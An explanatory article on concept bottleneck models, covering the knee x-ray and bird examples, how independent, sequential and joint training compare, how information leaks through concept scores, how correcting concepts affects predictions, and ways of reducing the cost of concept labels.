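# Concept bottleneck models and how they are trained

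## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of properties that people have named, called concepts, such as whether a bird has a red wing. It then computes the prediction from those estimates alone. The layer of estimates is called the bottleneck because whatever the model uses of its input has to pass through it. The design belongs to interpretable machine learning, which studies how to build models that people can inspect. It is useful because a user can see which concepts a prediction rests on, correct a wrong estimate and get a new prediction.

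### One knee, from x-ray to grade

Knee arthritis is a good example because radiologists already grade it using concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Their data contain 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's measure of severity, which runs from 0 to 3 in the paper's version. The ten concepts are also radiologists' readings, and they cover bone spurs, hardened bone (sclerosis) and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee.

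The model receives an x-ray as a grid of 512 by 512 pixels. A ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, turns the pixels into a list of features, and one further layer turns the features into ten numbers, one per concept. Suppose the numbers for bone spurs and joint space narrowing on the inner side are high and the rest are low. A small three-layer network then predicts the grade, perhaps 2.1, from those ten numbers alone. A radiologist who looks at the picture and finds that the supposed spur is an artifact of the image can lower that number and run the small network again. If the predicted grade drops, the original prediction depended on the spur.

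Koh and colleagues write the model as ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps the input x to k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those scores to the predicted label ŷ. A hat marks a prediction, so c and y are the true concepts and the true label. Notation varies between papers. For example, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses f for the concept predictor and g for the label predictor.

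### Scores, labels and two kinds of accuracy

Knee concepts come in degrees, so g can predict them directly as quantities. Many other concepts are yes-or-no. The standard benchmark, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species with attributes such as "has a red wing". For yes-or-no concepts, g outputs a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05.

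The designer then has to decide whether f receives soft or hard concepts. Soft concepts are real-valued scores, either logits or probabilities. Hard concepts are zeros and ones, which the model gets by applying a threshold to the probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both become 1, so f does not receive the model's degree of confidence or any other information encoded in the exact value.

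Researchers evaluate a concept bottleneck model by its task accuracy, which is how often it predicts the right label, and its concept accuracy, which is how often it predicts the right concepts. For continuous scales like the knee grade, they report the size of the error instead. The two accuracies can differ widely. One of Koh and colleagues' bird models got 3.1% of its concept predictions wrong and 19.9% of its species predictions wrong. Measuring both helps with debugging, because a wrong label can come from g predicting a concept incorrectly or from f predicting the wrong label from correct concepts.

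Concept accuracy also depends on where the true concepts come from. The knee readings are instance-level labels because a radiologist read each x-ray, and two knees with the same grade can have different spurs. The bird labels in Koh and colleagues' experiments are class-level. Crowdworkers had tagged every photograph for 312 attributes, but they were not bird experts and often disagreed about details such as whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the tag "black wings", every crow photograph was given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. The vote removes much of the noise, but it can also give a bird attributes that it lacks because of its sex or age, or that a branch hides in the photograph.

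### The assumption behind the design

A concept bottleneck model can match an unconstrained model of the same kind, which predicts the label directly, only if the concepts capture everything in the input that matters for the label. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this assumption as y ⊥ x | c in their survey of the field, *What's in the Bottle?*. It means that once the concepts are known, the input gives no more information about the label. In the knee example, if two x-rays had identical readings on all ten concepts, nothing else in the images would help predict their grades.

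A concept set that meets this condition is complete. Completeness is hard to check and easily fails, as it did in the knee data. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, which left most knees of grade 0 and grade 1 with nearly the same concept values. Koh and colleagues therefore merged the two grades into one label. When the label can't be changed and the concept set is incomplete, either the model loses accuracy because it lacks the information the concepts leave out, or that information gets into the concept scores some other way.

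Leakage is information about the label that the concept scores carry but that is not part of what the concepts mean. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links it to soft scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures it as I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), which is how much the soft scores ĉ reduce uncertainty (H) about the label y once the hard concepts c are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, where the score for one concept carries extra information about another. High concept accuracy does not rule out either kind, because a score can always fall on the correct side of the threshold and still carry extra information in its exact value.

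An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value at test time and recomputes the label. If f takes logits as input, a 0 or 1 would be on the wrong scale, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. On the knee data, they simulated an expert by substituting the true readings. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

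Such a change is made in the model, not in the patient, so the concepts have to be informative about the label but need not cause it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Replacing a wrong swelling score with the right one can still improve the predicted grade, even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the joint.

### Attribute classifiers and their defeat

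The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, age, hair colour and eyeglasses, ran them on each photograph, and gave the two lists of scores to a final classifier. This reached 83.62% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of uncontrolled photographs. Adding classifiers that measured how much a part of the face resembled the same part of a reference person's face raised accuracy to 85.29%, the best result at the time. The system did not have a strict bottleneck, because the final classifier also received six measurements of pose and image quality.

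Labeling took the most time because each trait needed at least 500 positive and 500 negative examples. Kumar and colleagues hired online workers, kept only the labels on which three workers agreed, and collected more than 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, wanted attributes for a different purpose: recognising animals for which the system had no training pictures at all, a problem that researchers call zero-shot learning. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and took from earlier psychological work a table of how strongly people associate each kind with 85 attributes. Their classifiers learn the attributes from some animals. A new animal then needs only a row in the table. The prediction rule is

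f(x) = argmax_c ∏_m p(a_m^c | x) / p(a_m^c)

where a_m^c is the value that attribute m takes for class c. For each candidate animal the rule multiplies, over all the attributes, the probability that the image shows the value in the animal's row, divided by how common that value is among the training animals. The animal with the largest product wins. In the terms used above, the concept labels are class-level and f is a fixed formula with nothing to train.

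Neither system held its lead for long. On faces, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DeepFace*, trained a nine-layer neural network on four million photographs labeled only with the person's identity. It reached 97.35% on the benchmark where the attribute classifiers had scored 83.62% alone and 85.29% combined with the resemblance classifiers. Kumar and colleagues had measured human performance there at 99.20%. Some of the network's advantage over the attribute classifiers is surely due to data, since each of the 65 attribute classifiers had learned from roughly a thousand examples. But the network could learn from millions of identity labels, and nobody had attribute labels on that scale.

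For animals and birds, the criticism was of the two-step method itself. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, pointed out that the attribute classifiers learn without regard to the final task, so they may be optimal for predicting attributes but not for predicting classes. The product in the formula also treats attributes as independent of one another, which they generally are not. Their alternative kept the attribute table but trained the system directly to rank the correct class highest, and it outperformed the two-step rule on both the animal and the bird dataset. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, tested Lampert's rule again on features from a modern network. It got 44.1% on ten unseen animals and 40.0% on fifty unseen bird species, both far above chance. They kept the rule in their comparison mainly because it had been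 so widely used.

By then end-to-end networks, which learn to map inputs to labels without named intermediate steps, had become the default. From 2018 on, a few systems with concept layers appeared for specific tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease, but Koh and colleagues revived the approach more generally. Their method takes any end-to-end network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a loss that penalises each unit for departing from its concept. The early systems had joined separately built classifiers, whereas here the concept predictor and the label predictor are parts of one network, and a developer can train them separately, one after the other or together. Koh and colleagues found that task accuracy was slightly higher than the unconstrained network's on the knee task and somewhat lower on the bird task, which weakened the belief that using concepts must greatly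 reduce accuracy.

### Why not read the concepts out of an ordinary network?

Concept labels can also be used without a bottleneck. One way is to train an ordinary network on the task label alone, then look for the concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Koh and colleagues compared such probes with bottleneck models. On the birds, the average concept error was 0.09 for the probes and 0.03 for the bottleneck models. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a predictor can keep its error low by favouring "absent". The F1 score is more informative here because it rewards finding the attributes that are present, and it was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. On the knees, the concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

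The bird concepts are labeled by class, so the species determines every concept, and a network that names the species correctly must contain the concept information in some form. The probes show only that a weighted sum of activations does not recover that information well. The knee result does not have this complication, and the gap there is also clear.

Even an excellent probe doesn't show how to intervene on a concept. A probe estimates a concept as w · h, where h is the vector of activations and w is the vector of the probe's weights. To set the concept to "no spur", someone would have to change h so that w · h drops, but infinitely many changes do that. Most of them also disturb other concepts, and the later layers may not use the direction w at all. Koh and colleagues conclude only that probe-based interpretations are suggestive, since one can seldom test whether the concept affected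 the prediction.

In multi-task training, the network learns to predict concepts and the label side by side from shared layers (c ← x → y). Koh and colleagues' multi-task bird model had a species error of 0.162, lower than the standard network's 0.175 and the best bottleneck's 0.199. But the label does not depend on the concept outputs, so editing a concept does not change the label. A third arrangement gives the label predictor f both the predicted concepts and the input. Editing a concept now changes the label, but the direct path from the input, known as a side channel, may still carry the network's original information about that concept and counteract the edit.

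In a concept bottleneck model, the label predictor f reads only the concept scores, so if someone changes one score and holds the others fixed, any change in the label comes from that edit. The model's structure guarantees this, but leakage weakens the guarantee, because replacing a score that carries information beyond its concept also removes that information.

### The size of the field

Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on these models. The number per year rose from 2 in both 2020 and 2021 to 6 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. They link the recent growth to large language models and to vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text and so let researchers obtain concepts without a team of annotators. More than 80% of the papers deal with images only, and the rest cover text, tables, video and time series. Nearly all the papers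 address classification, most often with soft scores and a linear label predictor.

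## How do independent, sequential and joint training differ?

A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts concepts from the input x and f predicts the label from those concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train g and f. Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on the concepts that g predicts. Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum of the concept loss and the label loss. The training method affects the model's accuracy and, more strongly, what happens when a user corrects a concept.

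### The three objectives

Suppose there are n training examples, and example i has an input xᵢ, true concepts cᵢ and a true label yᵢ. A concept loss L_C penalises the gap between a predicted and a true concept, and a label loss L_Y does the same for the label. Independent and sequential training choose g in the same way, by making the total concept loss as small as possible:

ĝ = argmin_g Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

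where j runs over the k concepts. They part ways over the input on which they fit f:

independent: f̂ = argmin_f Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

sequential: f̂ = argmin_f Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

An independently trained f learns from the true concepts but receives the predicted concepts ĝ(x) once the model is in use. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, call this a train-test mismatch and say that sequential training avoids it. Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes, but some mismatch probably remains because a network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones.

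Joint training has a single objective:

f̂, ĝ = argmin_{f,g} Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

In joint training, the label loss also changes g, so the concept scores can move away from the true concepts if that improves the label prediction. λ weights the concept loss against the label loss. As λ approaches 0, the concept loss drops out and the objective becomes that of the standard model, which predicts the label directly and whose middle layer need not match any concept. As λ grows, even a small increase in concept error outweighs any gain on the label, so g approaches the one sequential training would produce.

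Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best task accuracy among models whose concept accuracy stayed high on validation data. That gave λ = 1 for the knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. The bird loss adds up 112 concepts, so λ = 0.01 gives the average concept loss a weight of about 1.1.

### Logits or probabilities

For yes-or-no concepts, the developer must also choose whether to pass probabilities or logits to f. Independent training fits f only on zeros and ones, so probabilities are the natural input at test time. Koh and colleagues passed logits in their sequential and joint models.

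In joint training, the label loss reaches g through f, so a sigmoid between them multiplies the gradient for each concept by the sigmoid's slope, σ(ℓ)(1 − σ(ℓ)). That slope is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.045 at a logit of 3, so the label loss hardly changes a concept that g already scores confidently. Koh and colleagues suspected that this made training harder. Their joint bird model had a species error of 0.199 with logits and 0.224 with probabilities.

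But the version with probabilities responded better to corrections. A user can set a probability directly to 0 or 1, without the percentile workaround that logits need. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) passed probabilities to f in both independent and joint models, then used a selection rule to choose which concepts to ask a person about. They describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar. So some of the trouble with correcting joint models probably comes from the scale of the scores.

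Logits also carry more detail than probabilities. Logits of 3 and 6 become probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.998, which are almost the same input to f. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured the effect on an artificial dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. A classifier that received the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% when g passed on raw scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid squashed them first. Both figures are well above what the concepts can support, so the extra accuracy came from leakage.

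### An unreliable concept

A made-up case shows why independent and sequential training lead to different label predictors. Suppose a clinic calls a knee "severe" exactly when the joint space is narrow (concept 1), and half of the knees are severe. Bone spurs (concept 2) match the label in 90% of x-rays. The concept predictor is right about narrowing only 70% of the time but right about spurs 95% of the time. Its errors are independent, and it passes hard concepts to the label predictor f.

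Independent training fits the label predictor f on the true concepts. There, narrowing predicts the label perfectly, so f copies it and ignores the other concept. On new x-rays, f uses the predicted narrowing and is right 70% of the time, or 100% if a radiologist corrects both concepts.

Sequential training fits f on the predictions. Predicted narrowing matches the label 70% of the time. Predicted spurs match it when the concept matches the label and g is right, or when both fail at once:

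0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

When the two predictions disagree, the one for spurs (concept 2) is more likely to match the label, so f copies it and is right 86% of the time. Correcting both concepts raises accuracy only to 90%, because f still copies concept 2. If a radiologist corrects only the narrowing, which alone defines the label, the output does not change.

Sequential training therefore gives the better model unless someone will correct its predicted concepts, in which case independent training does. The gap is this wide because g predicts the most important concept poorly. When g is accurate, the predicted concepts are close to the true ones, so the two methods fit nearly the same f.

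### A shortcut through the background

Joint training can also go wrong because g itself can change. For example, a model might distinguish two equally common bird species using one concept, "has a red wing", which matches the species in 90% of photographs. A detector based on the wing itself identifies the concept correctly 95% of the time. By the same calculation as before, a model using this detector names the species correctly 86% of the time. The photographs also contain a background cue, such as reeds behind the bird, that matches the species 97% of the time.

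If g reports the reeds under the name "red wing", task accuracy rises from 86% to 97%. Concept accuracy falls, but not by much:

0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.876

If the error rates are used as the losses, the total loss is 0.14 + 0.05λ for the wing detector and 0.03 + 0.124λ for the reed detector. The reed detector has the lower total when λ is below about 1.5. At λ = 1 the totals are 0.19 for the wing detector and 0.154 for the reed detector, and at λ = 2 they are 0.24 and 0.278. Real training uses smooth losses, so the threshold would be different, but a small λ would still favor the reed detector and a large λ the wing detector.

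Few people would be alarmed by a concept accuracy of 87.6%, but corrections reveal the shortcut. When a user enters the true wing colour, both models are limited to the 90% accuracy that the concept allows. This raises the accuracy of the model that uses the wing by four points and lowers that of the model that uses the reeds by seven, because the correction removes the reed cue.

Koh and colleagues saw this on real data. They trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 as a control, so that the label loss dominated. Its concept scores aligned less well with the true concepts, and its error rose slightly when they replaced the scores with the radiologists' readings. Anyone who trains jointly can run the same check on validation data. If correcting every concept raises the label error, λ is probably too small.

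### Accuracy and corrections on real data

The table gives Koh and colleagues' results on held-out data. The bird columns show the share of wrong predictions, and the knee columns show root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error size that gives large errors more weight.

| Training | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade RMSE | Knee concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
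| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard model | 0.175 | – | 0.441 | – |

On the knee data, all three methods did at least as well as the standard model, and the differences were small. The independent model's result varied by about 0.024 between random restarts, which is at least as large as its gap to the others. On the bird data, independent and sequential training had nearly the same error rate, about 6.5 percentage points higher than the standard model's, and joint training closed most of that gap.

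*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which introduces a design with nested sets of concepts, also reports similar bird accuracies for its independent and sequential baselines, 70.38% and 69.87%. Koh and colleagues' error rates correspond to 76.0% and 75.7%. Implementation differences therefore shifted accuracy by about six points, ten times as much as the choice between these two methods.

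Joint training also had the lowest concept error on the birds, even though it lets g drift. This is probably because the bird concepts are class-level labels, so learning to tell species apart also helps g predict their shared attributes. The knee concepts are instance-level, and there the joint model's concept error was slightly higher than the others', though the difference was close to the range of random variation.

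On the knee task, the independent model started with slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models, but had the lowest error once Koh and colleagues had replaced all ten concepts with true values. They explain this the same way as the matching result in the made-up clinic. The independent f learned from true concepts, so corrections make its input more like what it saw in training, while they make the input of the other two less like what those saw. Corrections also helped the independent model most on the bird task, where Koh and colleagues corrected groups of related concepts in random order, and only when the relevant part of the bird was visible.

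A later experiment on the same x-rays shows how large the gain could be. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports that an independently trained f had an RMSE of 0.44 with predicted concepts and 0.16 with the true values of all ten concepts.

Correcting only some of the concepts has less predictable effects. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which studies models that limit the information in each score, tested a random series of corrections. The accuracy of ordinary joint models with soft scores dipped markedly partway through. Models with hard concepts avoided much of the leakage and did well after many corrections, but their accuracy started lower and improved slowly over the first few.

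### How much leaks

Margeloiu and colleagues also designed a direct test for leakage. They trained knee models with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared each with an oracle, a label predictor that receives the true value of that concept. If a model's concept score contains information only about that concept, the model should not beat the oracle by much, since the oracle's input has no errors.

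Across the ten concepts, RMSE ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle and from 0.44 to 0.50 for the joint models. For the tenth concept, the joint model reached 0.44 and the oracle 0.80, so a single number labelled as one radiological sign supported a prediction about as good as the standard model's, which had an RMSE of 0.441. Margeloiu and colleagues used λ = 1, as Koh and colleagues did, so the concept loss was not unusually weak. With only one concept in the bottleneck, however, distorting the score reduces the label loss by an unusually large amount. The result therefore shows what joint training can do, and a ten-concept model may leak less.

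They describe the independent and sequential models as similar to the oracle. That is fair for the independent models, but the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. These gaps are small compared with those of the joint models but larger than the variation between runs, so g's predictions carry some information about the grade even when g is trained without grades.

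Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a sequential model to tell odd from even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the label predictor f should do no better than chance, but it was 69% accurate.

Each soft score depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary for the concept. A 9 may lie nearer to the 4s than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score for "is a 4". Across the dataset, these tiny differences preserve part of the arrangement of the images. Position along the single direction in which the images vary most was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with that position. Sequential training fits f on these scores, so f can learn to use the tiny differences, whereas independent training fits f on zeros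 and ones, which don't contain them.

A model can also predict well from meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues split the digit images with random planes and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. A sequential model using soft scores told odd digits from even ones with 59% accuracy from one random concept and 92% from a hundred, compared with 99% for a classifier on the raw pixels. With hard versions of the same concepts, accuracy rose from 56% to 78%. Thresholding the scores therefore reduces the leakage, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can still describe an image quite well.

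If a model with a hundred concepts predicts the label accurately, that doesn't show that the concepts are relevant to the label, because a random set of the same size might do nearly as well. Retraining with random concepts would give a baseline, and so would comparing the accuracy of the label predictor f on soft concept scores with its accuracy on true concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested joint training with an incomplete concept set. Their label is positive when at least two of three independent conditions hold, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Half of the time the two known conditions agree, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the missing condition, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts is 75%. The joint model exceeded 90% at every λ from 0.001 to 0.1, and its two concept scores partly predicted the missing condition. A much larger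 λ stopped this, but accuracy dropped significantly.

Koh and colleagues favoured joint training for its accuracy. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that produces interpretable concepts, predictions based on those concepts, and useful corrections. Their evidence supports this when the concept set is nearly complete, as with the ten knee concepts.

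### Training on simulated corrections

Several researchers have looked for methods between the three, and the simplest changes the training schedule. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) train g alone for the first half of training, using only the concept loss. They then train f and g jointly at a lower learning rate, so that the label loss makes small adjustments to concepts that g has already learned. They aimed to combine joint training's accuracy with sequential training's greater resistance to tampering with the concepts.

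Another approach prepares the label predictor f for corrections by making them during training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced a procedure called RandInt for models that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. At each training step, each concept's predicted value has a fixed probability, p_int, of being replaced by the true one. The label predictor is therefore trained on mixtures of predicted and true concepts, as it would receive when a user corrects only some of them.

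The same idea applies to ordinary scores, where it connects two of the original methods, joint and independent training. Training is joint at p_int = 0 and independent at p_int = 1, because f then receives only true concepts and the label loss never reaches g. Values in between let a developer choose how much to prepare f for corrections.

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) identifies two faults in RandInt. It penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty, so training does not specifically push the model to improve with more help. It also treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, while a sensible user would start with the most useful ones.

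The intervention-aware model simulates a series of corrections at each training step. It starts from a random set of corrected concepts and samples the number T of further corrections. A small added network, the policy, picks which concept to correct next. It learns to imitate a greedy rule that uses the true label to pick the concept whose correction most raises that label's probability. The label loss combines the errors before and after the series, weighted 1 to γ^T, where γ is at least 1. With γ = 1.1 and ten corrections, for example, the error after the series gets 72% of the weight. In the 2023 experiments, these models clearly outperformed the alternatives when they received corrections and stayed competitive without any. After training, the policy can also suggest which concept a person should check first.

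### Should leakage always go?

All of this work tries to remove or contain leakage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake when the concepts are incomplete, which he takes to be the normal case. With an incomplete concept set, a model without leakage can't be accurate, whatever the training method. He calls leakage benign when it satisfies both sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the model's other activations hold all the information about the label that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that the information about each concept sits in the part of the model that a correction overwrites, so correcting a concept leaves the other information in place.

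To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the label error after true concepts replace all the predicted ones. Independent training is the limiting case in which this loss outweighs everything else. He tested the loss on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. An independent model classified 47.61% of species correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units, trained with the added loss, reached 73.31%, and corrections improved it further. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model did.

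Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights of the two label predictors. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average the two lists shared 4.3 inputs. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. He infers that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way, and asks why it should count as less interpretable. One answer is that the lists cover only the largest weights. The leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy have to come from the unnamed units, so a user who reads only the concepts can't see what produced the gain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that any explanation from an incomplete set of concepts would be partial too.

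A follow-up that he co-wrote, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), proves that benign leakage doesn't make corrections safe, because a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. As a contrived example, suppose the label equals the concept, g gets the concept wrong 10% of the time, and a side channel carries a flag that is 1 exactly when g is wrong. Then f can reverse g's answer whenever the flag is 1, and the label is always right. If a user corrects g's mistakes, the flag stays at 1 in those cases, so f reverses the correct answers and accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. The 2026 defence had conceded that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on what f has learned.

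The added loss would deal with this example, since it penalises errors after full correction, but in practice users correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained models with a side channel on each set. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With the added loss, the average label loss was lower after all 50 corrections than before the first. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

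They then added a second loss, which samples a partly corrected state during training, corrects one more concept, and penalises any increase in the label loss. This cut the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% figure overstates the harm, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting value at any step, by any amount. The average worst increase was only 0.0054, and the second loss reduced it to 0.0004. Still, about half of the orders contain a step at which the user would have been slightly better off making no corrections.

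### Which method for which job

Independent training is the best choice when experts will check many of the concepts and the set is close to complete, as with the knee x-rays. It requires true concept labels for fitting f as well as g, and its uncorrected predictions are poor if g is unreliable on an important concept. It also performs much worse when concepts are missing, as the 47.61% result on 22 bird concepts shows.

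Joint training suits a model that will mostly run without corrections and has to be as accurate as possible. Its concept scores need more scrutiny than those from independent or sequential training. Even when concept accuracy is high, the developer should also compare the model with an oracle and measure the label error after correcting all the concepts. If the concept set is clearly incomplete and users will make corrections, it makes sense to add a side channel and train on simulated corrections, including partial ones.

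Sequential training is a practical compromise. The label never influences g, and f can adapt to g's errors, but f can still use any extra information in the soft scores. Sequential training is the obvious method when g already exists and the developer can't or won't retrain it. A developer can also keep one g and fit a new f for each labelling task.

Knab and colleagues find no dominant training method in their 2026 survey. In their table of more than 100 works, a little over 40 use only joint training, about as many use only sequential training, and about ten use only independent training, which the leakage studies recommend. Independent training may be rare partly because many recent models get their concept scores from a vision-language model and have no true concept labels to fit f on.

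## Who labels the concepts, and how can the cost be cut?

Independent, sequential and joint training all need concept labels, which cost far more than the class labels an ordinary classifier needs. Each example needs a label for every concept. The CUB bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, so it needs 3,677,856 yes-or-no answers, compared with 11,788 species labels. Kumar and colleagues paid just under four cents for each of their face labels and collected about 125,000 a month. At those rates, the bird labels would cost about $147,000 and take more than two years. Expert time costs more, and the knee x-rays needed 363,690 readings by radiologists.

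Labeling concepts once per class takes much less work than labeling them for each image. Lampert and colleagues' table of animals and attributes had only 4,250 entries, however many photographs they used. But this works only when the class determines the concepts, and knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

Someone also has to choose the concepts, which takes knowledge of the task. If the list turns out to lack something important, annotators have to go through all the images again.

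Knab and colleagues therefore separate two questions: which concepts the model should use, and how it should detect them in the data. For the bird and knee datasets, people answered both. The cheaper methods automate one or both. Most start from a list of concepts and learn to detect each one, but some find recurring patterns in the data and name them afterwards.

### Labelling one image in ten

The most cautious way to save money is to keep the experts' list of concepts and label fewer images. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) assume that every training image has a class label but only a small share have concept labels. For each image without concept labels, their method predicts the concepts twice, once from similar images and once from the image itself, and training pushes the two predictions to agree.

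The neighbour guess uses an image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector. It finds the k labelled images whose vectors are closest to that of the unlabelled image and averages their concept labels, weighting each by the inverse of its distance. If the three nearest birds lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their weights are 10, 5 and 2.5. If only the nearest two have a red wing, the guess for "has a red wing" is 15/17.5, or about 0.86.

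The heatmap guess relies on the model representing each concept by a vector, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' concept embedding models do. The method compares that vector with the encoder's features at every position in the image, which gives a map of where the concept seems to appear. It averages the map into one score and applies a threshold. The whole objective is

L = L_task + λ₁ L_C + λ₂ L_align

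where L_task is the label loss on all images, L_C is the concept loss on the labelled ones, and L_align penalises disagreement between the two guesses on the rest. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) applies a similar combination of losses to medical images.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on images of birds, animals, white blood cells and skin lesions. With concept labels for 10% of the images, they report an average loss of 2.44 percentage points in concept accuracy and 3.93 in task accuracy, compared with the best model trained on all the labels. (Their results table gives 3.79 for task accuracy.) Task accuracy fell by 12 points on the birds, from 79.8% to 67.7%, but rose by almost 3 points on the animals.

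The bird and animal datasets are also an odd test of this method. Their concept labels are normally the same for every image in a class, and the method already assumes that every class label is known, so a developer could label one photograph per species and copy the labels to the rest. The medical datasets are more informative because two images of the same class can differ in their concepts. Concept accuracy on these datasets fell from 95.3% to 94.0% for blood cells and from 77.2% to 73.7% for skin lesions. Task accuracy hardly changed for the cells and fell by almost 6 points for the lesions.

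Concept accuracy depends mostly on the heatmap guess. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with the model's own concept predictions, concept accuracy on the blood cells dropped from 94.0% to 60.5%. Replacing the neighbour guess in the same way lowered accuracy by only about one point.

### Borrowing labels from another dataset

Concept labels don't have to come from the task's images. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a concept bank, a separate collection of images with and without each concept, to convert already trained networks into post-hoc concept bottleneck models.

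The method runs the bank through the frozen network and records the vector of activations h for each image. For each concept it fits a linear classifier that separates the images with the concept from those without. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, Cᵢ, is that concept's direction. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, write the concept score for a new image as

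ĉᵢ = ⟨h(x), Cᵢ⟩ / ‖Cᵢ‖²

which measures how far the image's activations extend along the concept's direction, in units of that direction's length. If Cᵢ is (2, 0) and h(x) is (3, 1), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. The only part left to train is a linear label predictor on these scores, and it needs only class labels.

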